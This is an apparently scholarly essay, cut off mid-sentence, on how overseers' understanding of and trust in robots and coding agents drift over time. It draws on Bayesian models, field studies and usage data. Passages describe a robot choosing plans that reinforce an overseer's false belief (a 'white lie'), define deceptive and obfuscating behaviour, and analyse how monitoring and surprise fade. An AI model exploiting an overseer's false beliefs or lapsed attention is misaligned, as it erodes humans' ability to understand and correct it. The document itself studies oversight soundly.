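*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports a test of whether people really move to something like the unknown model. Participants saw the beginning of a robot's route on an office map and had to name its goal. The instructions mentioned coffee and mail as possible goals and added that the robot might have other tasks. The robot could not turn back, so one roundabout route ruled out the mail and left coffee as the only named goal it could still reach. An observer who considered only those two goals should have answered coffee, but 27 of the 30 people who saw this route said the robot was after neither. When the robot took a direct route to the coffee, 28 of 31 people named the goal correctly.

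This is good evidence that people don't simply pick the best explanation offered, but weaker evidence for the unknown model. The map also showed a plant and a bin, which the researchers had added as distractions. A participant who answered "neither" may have had the bin in mind, which would be a new, specific guess rather than an admission of ignorance.

In another of these experiments, 22 people rated how surprising the same detour was on two maps. They gave it 8.2 out of 10 when the map offered many better routes and 7.6 when it offered fewer, a small and barely significant difference (p = 0.04). The Bayesian account predicts this, because a detour is harder to explain when the robot passes over more good options. An overseer's surprise therefore depends partly on how many alternatives they know about.

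The account is much less informative about what happens after the surprise. The unknown model makes no useful predictions, since it treats every behaviour as equally likely. After two sightings, the overseer who knows only the locked door and the unknown model should give the short route a chance of about 4% on the next delivery, and that chance can never rise above 5%, however often they see the robot take it. Yet anyone who had watched the robot use the door ten times would expect it to do so again, because they would have formed a new hypothesis, even one as thin as "it goes that way for some reason". Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people do this and that describing longer relationships would need a way to identify the new hypothesis.

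People sometimes imagine unflattering reasons for an unexplained action. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied "phantom costs", the hidden motives and risks that people imagine behind an oddly generous offer. In their online experiment, 292 people saw a picture of a human or a small robot with a box of cookies. The human or robot said it had cookies left over from eating with friends, and in half the cases it offered them $2 to eat one. Participants rated the story's plausibility at 5.45 out of 7 when the human told it and 2.75 when the robot did. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions and the less they trusted whoever made the offer.

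Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility without varying it directly, so suspicion may have made the story seem implausible rather than the reverse. A stranger offering money also differs greatly from a delivery robot on its rounds. Lebrun and colleagues mention other research in which some people reacted more charitably, assuming that a robot had hidden capacities when its words didn't fit its body, a guess that would be close to the truth in the hospital.

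### How expected behaviour can make a false belief stronger

A robot can avoid all this by doing what the overseer expects, but then the overseer may stay wrong about the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a robot mainly needs to plan for expectations when its real model isn't among those the observer considers, since otherwise it could just follow its optimal plan. When it chooses a plan that fits a false model, it reinforces that model. They suggest this could be called a white lie, because it is meant only to ease the interaction and involves no malice. In a milder version, which they describe as lying by omission, the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the observer expects. The hospital robot can't do this because it has only one optimal route.

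To work out the size of the effect for the service door, suppose the overseer watches the robot take the 12-step public route. The locked-door model gives this route a likelihood of 0.5. A robot with a pass could have saved 6 steps, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the pass model makes the long route about $e^3$, or 20, times less likely than the short one, for a likelihood of 0.025. The unknown model still gives 0.05. The table shows, to the nearest percent, what the overseer should believe after various sightings, starting from the original priors.

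| What the overseer has watched | Door is locked | Robot has a pass | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Short route | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| Public route | 99% | under 1% | 1% |
| Public route, then short route | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Public route twice, then short route | 99% | 1% | 1% |

After watching the robot make two deliveries along the public corridors, the overseer barely changes their beliefs when they see it go through the service door. They conclude that someone left the door open. Under the trust-based planner, the deliveries that earn the overseer's trust also lead them to believe that the robot has no pass, which makes them likely to misread the unexplained plans that follow.

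The calculation assumes that the overseer treats the robot's abilities as fixed and takes every delivery as equally good evidence of them. An overseer who knows that technicians sometimes issue new passes would change their mind faster. The calculation also carries beliefs over from one delivery to the next, while Sreedharan and colleagues developed their account for single interactions. They consider extending it to repeated interactions natural for some purposes, but warn that surprise needs more care, because a person may find the same odd behaviour less surprising the second time.

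An overseer can become less certain while moving closer to the truth. Sreedharan and colleagues define deceptive behaviour as behaviour that lowers the observer's belief in the true model, and obfuscating behaviour as behaviour that leaves the observer more uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one model has all the probability and grows as belief spreads across models. The overseer's initial beliefs have an entropy of 0.75 bits. Watching the short route once raises it to 1.27 bits, but moves the overseer closer to the truth. Watching the public route once lowers it to 0.12 bits and moves the overseer further from the truth. A designer who judged the robot by how confident its overseer felt would therefore wrongly choose the public route.

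### What happens to trust

The same updating also changes the overseer's trust. *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) uses the contract-based account of trust described earlier. Here the contract comes from the overseer's own idea of how someone should do the task, which is separate from their beliefs about the robot. Trust changes when new behaviour or information shifts the overseer's belief among the models.

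In the earlier delivery example, trust was appropriate despite a false belief because the robot had the same chance of being on time under both models. Trust can also be appropriate when the models differ, if their errors happen to cancel out.

Zahedi and colleagues describe a robot that has to make coffee with powder from a high shelf. Its supervisor considers four possibilities equally likely: the robot can reach the shelf, it can't, it has a device for reaching high places, or it can fetch another packet from a different room. Suppose the contract is to make the coffee within ten minutes, and the chances of success under these four models are 0.9, 0, 0.35 and 0.15. The supervisor's trust is the average, 0.35. If the robot has the reaching device, that trust is exactly right, even though three quarters of the supervisor's belief is in false models.

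In the hospital, a false belief can keep an overseer's trust closer to the right level than uncertainty does. Suppose the robot is on time in 95% of deliveries under every model the overseer can name, and the overseer gives it a 50% chance of being on time under the unknown model. Before seeing the robot take the short route, the overseer estimates a 90.5% chance of an on-time delivery. After two sightings, the estimate rises to 94% for an overseer who has guessed that the robot has a pass, and also for one who has wrongly decided that it ignores door restrictions. For an overseer who can't think of a reason, it falls to 62%, although the robot is no less punctual than before.

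Under the theory, the overseer also accepts the robot's decision if accepting has a higher expected value than refusing. If a successful delivery is worth 1, a failed one −4 and a refusal −0.5, they should accept when they think the chance of success is above 70%. The overseer with the false explanation lets the robot continue, and the one with no explanation stops a robot that was doing nothing wrong.

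To test the link between beliefs and trust, Zahedi and colleagues showed 42 people pictures of situations a robot might be in, only one of which would let it finish its task. They then ruled out some of the situations. Of the 21 people for whom this made success look more likely, 20 reported more trust afterwards, while 17 of the 21 for whom it made success look less likely reported less. The decrease was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but the test's degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers analyzed each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which makes a real change harder to detect. If trust were equally likely to go up or down, 17 or more decreases out of 21 would occur less than 1% of the time.

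Ratings of the robot's predictability did not differ significantly between the two groups. This makes sense, because a person who has learned that a robot is bound to fail can predict it well and still not trust it. The participants received facts about the robot and never saw it act, so the study supports the claim that beliefs about a robot affect trust in it, but doesn't test how people form those beliefs from its behaviour.

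### Experiments with unexpected actions

Several experiments have a robot do something unexpected and compare people who get an explanation with people who get a different one or none. Most of these experiments measure trust.

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later departed from it. The human and the robot held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four explanation conditions in the second debriefing. After the deviation, participants trusted the robot less and gave it lower ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity. The decline was smallest when the robot explained its change of course by citing what it had detected in its surroundings. Participants also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot. These results don't show whether participants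 knew why the robot had left its path or could have predicted when it would do so again.

In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) used a situation very like the service door. In a simulated military mission, 82 people, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. On a training run, the robot crossed a river by the bridge, as planned. On the next run, it turned off the planned route before the river came into view. The robot told half the participants that the river had dried up and that it had found a faster way, and gave the others no explanation.

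Right after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had not. Their ratings had stayed stable, while ratings of the silent robot had dropped. Ratings of the robot's ability and integrity followed the same pattern, but ratings of its benevolence did not fall significantly. So when a working robot does something odd, people seem to doubt its competence more than its motives, unlike the suspicious participants in the cookie experiment.

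The mission then failed for half of each group because the riverbed hadn't fully dried out and had turned to quicksand. The explanation these people had heard was wrong, but it had kept their trust up as well as a correct one, because everyone heard the same sentence and nobody could see the river. An explanation protects trust when people believe it, and an overseer who can't check it will believe a mistaken robot as readily as a correct one.

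People who had followed the silent robot regained much of their trust when the mission succeeded. Kox and colleagues attribute this to the good outcome. However, participants also learned from the message announcing the success that the riverbed had dried up and that the alternative route had got them there two minutes early. Because they received the missing explanation and the news of the success together, the experiment can't show which of the two restored their trust.

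There are other reasons for caution. Only the robot that explained itself spoke. Participants also had to follow the robot and could not stop it, which made them teammates more than overseers. Kox and colleagues asked participants whether the robot had kept to the plan, and the answers show that they noticed the deviation, but the researchers didn't test whether participants understood it.

Other studies come closer to measuring understanding but rely on people's own reports. Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, found that people rated a robot's surprising or undesirable behaviour as more understandable when the robot explained it. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) added a behavioural measure, but of trust rather than understanding. They gave supervisors a task of their own and looked at how willing the supervisors were to leave a new robot unwatched. Explaining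 the robot's expected behaviour helped offset the effect of its unfamiliarity.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people what explanations they would want from a robot. In one scenario, a robot told to put used cups in the dishwasher leaves them on the table and goes to open the dishwasher first. The odds that a participant wanted an explanation rose by a factor of 3.3 with each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale. Participants rated explanations that stated only the robot's overall goal an average of 1.6 out of 5 for usefulness. Explanations that named the circumstance behind the action, such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full, averaged 4.4.

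The Bayesian account may explain the gap. Someone who has just told the robot to load the dishwasher already knows its goal, so hearing the goal again doesn't favour one model of the robot over another, whereas the fact about its hands does. But these are ratings of usefulness, and Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the preferred explanations left people with more accurate beliefs.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, checked people's answers against the truth. They trained simulated agents to make coffee by made-up recipes in surroundings that never changed. Then they moved, blocked or removed an object, which disrupted the agents' behavior. Seventy participants watched videos of the results and tried to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four possible changes to it, so a random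 guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw the video and four still images from it. For 37 participants, each still came with a generated picture of what the surroundings would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
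| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

Without an explanation, people beat chance overall but were wrong nearly three times out of four. They did worst when the missing object had nothing to do with the coffee recipe. Only 1 of 33 found the cause, fewer than expected from guessing. The agent had come to depend on an irrelevant object, and people presumably looked for a sensible reason for its behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the true model's prior was too low for the evidence from the agent's behaviour to overcome.

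The agents failed because the researchers had deliberately made them brittle, so these numbers don't show how well people would interpret a robot that had found a better route. The explanations also raised participants' trust, although the agents had failed in every scenario. All the participants chose from a short list that included the right answer, whereas the hospital overseer would have to think of the pass unprompted, possibly while watching a robot that has always taken the public corridors before.

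## How understanding changes over weeks and months of use

In the hospital calculations, an overseer who already had the right explanation in mind needed only two sightings to become almost sure of it. But that overseer never forgot anything and had only a few deliveries to consider. Over months, real overseers forget some of what they knew and watch the robot less as they get used to it, while technicians keep changing the robot.

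Few researchers have tested people's knowledge of a machine for long enough to see how that knowledge changes. The closest evidence comes from research on a patrol robot in a care centre, cars with adaptive cruise control, and software agents that write code.

### Five weeks with a patrol robot

Gebellí and colleagues ran their patrol robot day and night for five weeks in the rehabilitation unit of a care centre, where it entered 7,656 rooms. The robot checked patients' rooms and sent an alarm to the nursing staff's phones if it found someone lying on the floor, someone standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. The researchers knew of no earlier long-term field study of how well people understand a robot.

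Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants answered the same questionnaire before and after a hands-on tutorial and then once a week, completing 105 questionnaires in all. Each of the six questions about the robot had five possible answers, so guessing would score 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also converted the confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, but they warn against comparing the two scores directly. Comparing how each one changes is safer.

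The researchers then sorted the questions by whether a person had any way of learning the answer. The tutorial explained what happens when someone responds to an alarm. Staff could also learn from working near the robot what it does after a closed-door alarm and how to help when something blocks its path. They had to press a button labelled "explain me more" on their phones during an alarm to learn how the robot detects a closed door or a standing person, because they could not learn this by watching it. If someone never pressed the button, the researchers counted the feature as unlearnable for that person. In the comparison before and after the tutorial, they counted everything the tutorial left out as unlearnable.

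| Comparison | Features | Subjective understanding | Objective understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before → after the tutorial (19 people) | Learnable | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.42 |
| | Unlearnable | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.30 (not significant) |
| Up to one week's work → a month or more | Learnable | 0.36 → 0.58 (not significant) | 0.30 → 0.37 (not significant) |
| | Unlearnable | 0.27 → 0.45 (not significant) | 0.20 → 0.17 (not significant) |
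| Correlation with hours logged in | Learnable | 0.62 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| | Unlearnable | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The tutorial taught people some of what it covered, but it also made them more confident about what it left out. During the deployment, staff who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app were likewise more confident about features they had no way of learning, and they answered fewer questions about them correctly. Gebellí and colleagues attribute this to wrong guesses that went uncorrected.

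Even on questions whose answers staff could have learned, their confidence rose strongly with hours of use while their accuracy hardly changed. Staff who had worked alongside the robot for a month or more still got only 37% of these questions right.

The questionnaire also asked staff how they knew each answer. Over the weeks, they began to say they had learned things by using the robot that they had earlier said they learned from the tutorial. They said many of their medium-confidence answers were guesses. The researchers suggest that familiarity with a machine makes people more confident in all their beliefs about it, including those about parts they have only imagined.

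In the care centre, people's confidence that they understood the robot started near the bottom of the scale and rose. In an earlier proposal, Gebellí and colleagues had expected people to overestimate their understanding at first and become less confident with experience. Rising confidence is the worse pattern for an overseer, because someone who is losing confidence has a reason to ask questions.

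### Did anyone's understanding get worse?

The correlation of −0.40 suggests that people lost knowledge as they used the robot, but the way the researchers sorted the questions could also have produced it. Anyone who asked for an explanation of how the robot detects closed doors left the unlearnable group for that question. Heavy users probably saw more alarms and so had more chances to ask. The heavy users who remained had never asked, and they may have known less from the start.

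The tests of the correlations with hours also treat 67 questionnaires as if they came from 67 different people, when they came from at most 31. If each person counted only once, the p-value would be about 0.10 instead of the reported 0.004 for the rise in confidence on unlearnable features, and about 0.03 instead of less than 0.001 for the fall in accuracy. That correction is too strict, because a person's answers in different weeks still add some information, so the true strength of the evidence lies between the reported and corrected values.

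Comparing staff by weeks worked avoids some of these problems, and none of the four differences in that comparison was significant. But the reported numbers don't fit together well. The standardised increases in confidence were 0.83 and 0.77. With the reported group sizes of 23 and 28, these would normally give p-values below 0.01, but the paper reports 0.10 and 0.12. Those p-values would fit groups of about nine, so the tests may have used fewer values than the paper states, and the rise in confidence over the weeks may be real. The changes in accuracy were small in any case. The people compared were also not always the same, because holidays and irregular shifts meant only about 15 staff filled in each round.

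The questions also limit the conclusions. During the deployment, both unlearnable questions were about how the robot senses things, not what it would do next. Knowing how it senses things can still help people predict what it will do. The robot assumes a door is closed when it can't find a path into the room, so someone who knew this could expect a false alarm when a bed blocks the doorway. But the study doesn't show that staff became worse at predicting the robot's next move. Scores on the unlearnable questions were close to guessing from the first week, so staff had little knowledge to lose.

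The care centre results are good evidence of one form of drift, in which confidence grows but accuracy does not. They are only weak evidence that people's beliefs moved further from the truth. Nobody varied how much the staff trusted the robot or whether it explained its unexpected actions, so the results describe ordinary contact with a robot that people could question whenever it raised an alarm.

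### What drivers learn and what they forget

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. It has limits, so drivers need to know when to take over. Their understanding of it is therefore a useful comparison for an overseer's understanding of a robot, and researchers have followed drivers' mental models of the system for weeks.

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (2013), Beggiato and Krems divided 51 people into three matched groups and gave each group a different description of the system. One description listed all its potential failures, another left them out, and the third was incorrect. According to Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, experience brought even incorrect and incomplete mental models closer to a realistic view of what the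 system could do. An idealised description raised trust at first, but trust fell steadily as drivers ran into limits it hadn't mentioned.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Driving with the system corrected their false beliefs about it, but only about situations they encountered on the road. Limits they never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models, even though they had all received the same full training at the start.

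The drivers' trust did not decline as they lost some of the knowledge that should have made them careful. It followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice produces the same proportional change, so the step from the first drive to the second is as large as the step from the fifth to the tenth. In practice, trust levelled off fairly high after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel.

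The Bayesian account of the overseer's beliefs doesn't predict that drivers lose knowledge of limits they never encounter. A driver who never meets heavy rain learns nothing about how the system copes with it, so a perfect reasoner would go on believing whatever the manual said. Beggiato and colleagues attribute the loss to memory, arguing that knowledge fades unless experience activates it, so they recommend reminding drivers of the limits from time to time. Drivers may also conclude that a failure doesn't happen because they have never seen it, though the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

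An overseer could forget a robot's explanation in the same way. Someone who hears about the hospital robot's pass once and then stops watching might forget it within a few weeks. Overseers are most likely to forget facts that seldom come up, and trust makes those facts come up even less often.

Suppose the hospital robot makes ten deliveries a day and runs into one of its limits in 1 delivery in 100. It still completes the delivery, so only someone who is watching finds out. At the monitoring rates Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated for their planner, an overseer at the lowest level of trust watches 72% of deliveries and sees the limit about once every 14 days. An overseer at the highest level watches 23% and sees it about once every 43 days. No one has measured how long this knowledge lasts without use, but the drivers lost some of theirs within two months.

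An overseer would probably learn less from experience than these drivers did, for two reasons. First, drivers are in the car whenever the system is running, while the overseer of a trusted robot is usually doing something else. Second, a driver has to act when cruise control reaches a limit, which makes the event hard to ignore. An unexplained optimal plan usually reveals an ability instead, such as opening a door, and nothing happens to an overseer who fails to notice it.

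The driving evidence also covers only a short period of use. Ten drives came to about seven hours at the wheel, and the drivers were all beginners. According to *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), many studies of the system had used people with no experience of it, so researchers knew little about how experienced users drive with it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) tracked drivers for several weeks in more heavily automated cars, which control their own speed, distance and lane position. But it studied workload, arousal and attentiveness, which are better measures of monitoring than of knowledge.

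### When the machine changes

An overseer's understanding can also become less accurate when the robot changes but the overseer's beliefs don't. Software agents are a good place to look for this because their makers change them every few months. These programs carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands. The person who assigns the task can usually watch the agent and stop it, much like a robot's overseer.

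Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an example of how fast such a program can change. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code, the company's agent that mostly does software work, doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it. Anyone who still judged the agent in December by its August performance would have badly underestimated it.

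Over the same months, staff stepped in less often, with the average falling from 5.4 times per session to 3.3. They may have revised their view of the agent, but the average could also have fallen just because the agent failed less often and gave them fewer reasons to step in.

Anthropic also finds that people grant the agent less freedom than it could handle. Users' beliefs may lag behind the agent's abilities, but caution could explain the finding equally well. A person may know exactly what an agent can do and still want to check its work on something important.

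The way an agent asks for permission can change too. Claude Code used to ask the user before most actions unless the user chose otherwise. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in this mode a second model, in place of the user, reviews the agent's actions. A user who missed the announcement might take the lack of questions to mean that the agent was doing nothing that needed permission.

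These sources show that agents change in ways that could leave their users' beliefs out of date, but not how often that happens. Measuring that would require testing what users expect of an agent just before an update and again some time after it, and none of the sources describes such a test.

### What approvals and interruptions can show

Usage data are much more informative about monitoring. Claude Code's users could choose to approve all its actions automatically, and Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

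Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubles, but the increase is only 4 turns in every 100.

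Some of the increase may be a side effect of automatic approval. A user who approves each action can refuse one when the agent asks, while a user who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt. We can work out how large this effect would need to be to explain the whole increase. Let $m$ be the share of turns that people interrupt under manual approval and $a$ the share under automatic approval, and suppose that neither changes with experience. If sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns, then

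$$0.8m + 0.2a = 0.05$$

$$0.6m + 0.4a = 0.09$$

which gives $m = 0.01$ and $a = 0.21$. People would have to interrupt one turn in five under automatic approval and only one in a hundred under manual approval. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably do something else differently as well, such as giving the agent harder tasks.

The comparison is also between different people. Anthropic's approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published them five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the beginning.

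Even a perfect record of interruptions would be weak evidence of how well users understand an agent, because a user may interrupt either from knowing the agent well enough to see a mistake coming or from knowing it so badly that it surprised them. Anthropic had its model classify the reasons for interruptions, and the most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither category shows whether the user had expected the problem.

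Approvals are just as hard to interpret. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in August 2026, users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the whole plans it asked them to approve. These people were paying attention to what the agent meant to do, and much less to each step. The trust-based planner represents monitoring as a single probability of watching a task, so it can't represent an overseer who checks plans but approves the steps with little scrutiny. A click also doesn't prove that anyone read the request, and in a test with paid participants, people approved more dangerous commands as their sessions grew longer.

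Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. In about 400,000 sessions, users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the task left more to the agent. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, as judged by a classifier from the transcripts. An accountant can know what a spreadsheet should contain without knowing how the agent will produce it.

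People may also watch less because they run out of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated that the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to see. The planner does not account for limited time, but an overseer with twenty robots would watch each one less than an overseer with one robot would, even if they trusted the robots very little.

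Asking users what happened doesn't solve the problem either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference analysed data with the help of an AI agent. At four points where the analysis could reasonably go either way, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The participants, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

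Afterwards, most participants remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This shows that people can describe accurately what they and an agent did together and still leave out the agent's influence. The participants did only one task and were not asked to predict the agent's behaviour, so the result isn't evidence of drift.

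A prediction test would be more useful. Before the agent starts a turn, the program could occasionally prompt the user to predict which files the agent will change and rate how sure they are, then compare the prediction with what the agent does. If a company gave new and experienced users the same kinds of tasks to predict, it could begin to tell whether users understand the agent better with experience or only become more familiar with it.

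### The missing experiment

None of the robot, driving or software studies described so far tests the central question directly. A direct test would vary whether a trusted robot takes unexplained optimal actions and track how well its overseers can predict what it does.

Kazi, Stanton and colleagues used the most similar design in *Designer Driving*. Fifteen people drove in a simulator over ten days with one of three versions of adaptive cruise control, which was reliable all of the time, half of the time or never. The researchers examined the drivers' trust and the type of conceptual model they had of the system. But the study varied the system's reliability, whereas a robot's unexplained optimal plan normally works. Each group also had only five people, so a comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about two standard deviations or larger. Detecting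 a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 people per group.

A direct experiment could use the hospital robot, in simulation or in a real building, and run for at least two months.

1. **Build trust.** For the first two weeks, every robot takes the route its overseer expects. The researchers measure trust by how often people leave the robot unwatched when a failed delivery would cost them something.
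2. **Vary the robot's behaviour.** They then assign each overseer at random to one of three robots. One keeps taking the expected route, one takes the short route and explains why, and one takes the short route without explanation.
3. **Vary the watching.** Half the overseers of each robot decide for themselves when to watch. The other half watch a fixed share of deliveries.
4. **Test predictions.** Once a week, everyone draws the route they expect for several new deliveries and rates their confidence. Some of these deliveries involve a door that the robot's pass doesn't open, which would separate people who think it has a pass from people who think it ignores restrictions.
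5. **Change the robot.** Late in the experiment, every robot gets access to another door, and the researchers record how long the overseers' predictions take to catch up.

Fixing how often some overseers watch helps distinguish two ways a silent robot could harm understanding, which would need different remedies. If the silent robot's overseers make worse predictions than the explaining robot's overseers even when both groups watch equally often, they are misreading what they see. If the gap appears only among overseers who choose when to watch, they are missing evidence.

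Weekly testing will probably make people think about the robot's route more than an ordinary overseer would, because they have to draw it every week. The researchers could check for this effect by testing some people only at the end. They should also keep everyone in the analysis, including people who never watch the robot, because those people's understanding is the most in doubt.

Overseers who watch a silent robot might end up with a more accurate model of it than overseers whose robot always does what they expect. In the service-door example, the overseer's understanding became more accurate after watching the unexplained short route and less accurate after watching the expected one. That advantage could disappear if overseers rarely watch, or if they never think of a pass as the explanation, so it isn't clear which robot's overseers would do worst.

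## Why surprise becomes a weaker warning and real errors are missed

When a robot does something that doesn't fit the overseer's model of it, their surprise is a warning to look more closely and perhaps to stop the robot. Other automated systems, such as autopilots, can surprise the people who run them in the same way, an effect that *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018) calls "automation surprise". In the Bayesian account of the overseer's beliefs, the warning is a rising probability that the robot follows some model they haven't thought of.

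Surprise is a useful warning only if the overseer responds to it. A trusted robot that follows optimal plans without explaining them keeps surprising the overseer while doing nothing wrong, and over many deliveries the overseer may learn to disregard the surprise.

### A formula for fading surprise

In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020), Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues asked when a designer should change a robot's surroundings to make its behaviour look normal. In one example, a robot waiter can't fit between two tables and puzzles customers by going the long way round. The restaurant could put up barriers to show that the gap is closed. Barriers cost money once, but the detour may puzzle a regular customer on every visit. To compare that expense with the repeated confusion, the researchers had to add up surprise over many repetitions of the same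 task.

They assumed that people are most surprised the first time. With each repetition, there is a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the person starts to ignore the odd behaviour, which from then on counts as no surprise at all. If the first sighting counts as 1, the second counts on average as $\gamma$, the third as $\gamma^2$, and so on. The total over $T$ repetitions is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

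With $\gamma$ at 0.9, ten repetitions add up to about 6.5 instead of 10. Fifty add up to 9.95, and the total never reaches 10.

The extra work a robot does to avoid surprising people doesn't shrink with repetition. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this with simulated delivery trucks. The human wrongly believed that trucks could be loaded and unloaded wherever the driver was. A new rule that drivers must get out before loading or unloading would make the plans look normal, but would add steps to every delivery. They tried four weights for surprise and up to 50 repetitions. Their optimiser found changes worth making for a single repetition, but none at any of the four weights for 50.

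A rough calculation shows why. In the main set of truck problems, with a single repetition, the changes removed an average of 0.66 units of surprise per delivery and added 0.71 to the robot's plan cost. Surprise had a weight of 1 and plan cost a weight of 0.25, so the added plan cost counted as about 0.18 per delivery. Making the changes added a one-time cost of about 0.2. If those averages held over ten repetitions, the changes would reduce surprise by 0.66 × 6.5 = 4.3 and add 0.2 + 10 × 0.18 = 2.0 in costs. Over fifty repetitions, they would reduce surprise by only 6.6 and add 9.1 in costs.

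This happens because the new rule lengthens every delivery. The restaurant barriers don't lengthen the waiter's route, and the optimiser rejected them for a single visit but chose them when each customer might come ten times. Fading surprise therefore favours leaving odd behaviour in place over a long period only when making it look normal takes extra effort from the robot every time. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a designer who wants expected behaviour over a long period can give surprise a higher weight. They chose the value of 0.9 themselves and did not test it on people, so the formula is a plausible assumption about how surprise fades, but it isn't evidence that surprise fades at that rate.

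More important for oversight, the method counts surprise only as a burden on the human, so it rates an overseer who has stopped noticing the robot's detours the same as one who understands them. Fading surprise would also lower the trust-based planner's costs. In the earlier hospital example, the short route had a high cost at low levels of trust because a watching overseer would stop the robot at the service door. If the overseer no longer stops it, the short route has a cost of 6 whether or not anyone is watching, and the robot has no reason to take the expected route at any level of trust.

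### Understanding and indifference

Surprise can fade because the overseer works out that the hospital robot has a pass. Their surprise then becomes a more reliable warning, because they expect the robot at the service door and can save their attention for behaviour that a pass doesn't explain.

Surprise can also fade because the overseer has stopped caring why the robot goes that way. They still don't know the reason, but the supplies always arrive.

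Suppose someone mistypes a destination, and the robot uses its pass to enter an isolation ward that hospital rules bar it from. An overseer who knows about the pass and the rule will recognise the error. One who has stopped caring will see another strange turn, and one who wrongly believes that the robot ignores door restrictions will see what they expected.

A single fading factor can't distinguish these overseers. Asking how surprised they were by the last ten deliveries can't either, because all of them would report little surprise. The difference appears only when the robot does something that the right explanation doesn't cover.

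There is some evidence that people become indifferent. In the care-centre study, staff became more confident with use but not much more accurate, so people can become familiar with a system without understanding it better. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. One described examining the system's work at first and then letting it run: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

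Several interviewees deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or they were short of time, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had not been checking, often because something had gone visibly wrong. These are the recollections of a dozen people, but they suggest that overseers may be unable to report their own indifference while it lasts.

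### One surprise in 76

Even an overseer who still cares has a problem, because most of their surprises are false alarms. Under the planner's usual policy, the robot follows a plan it hasn't explained in about three quarters of the tasks that the overseer watches. Take 100 watched deliveries, and suppose that 75 look odd but are right, 24 look ordinary and are right, and 1 looks odd because the robot is making a real error. The overseer is surprised 76 times, so the chance that any one surprise is genuine is

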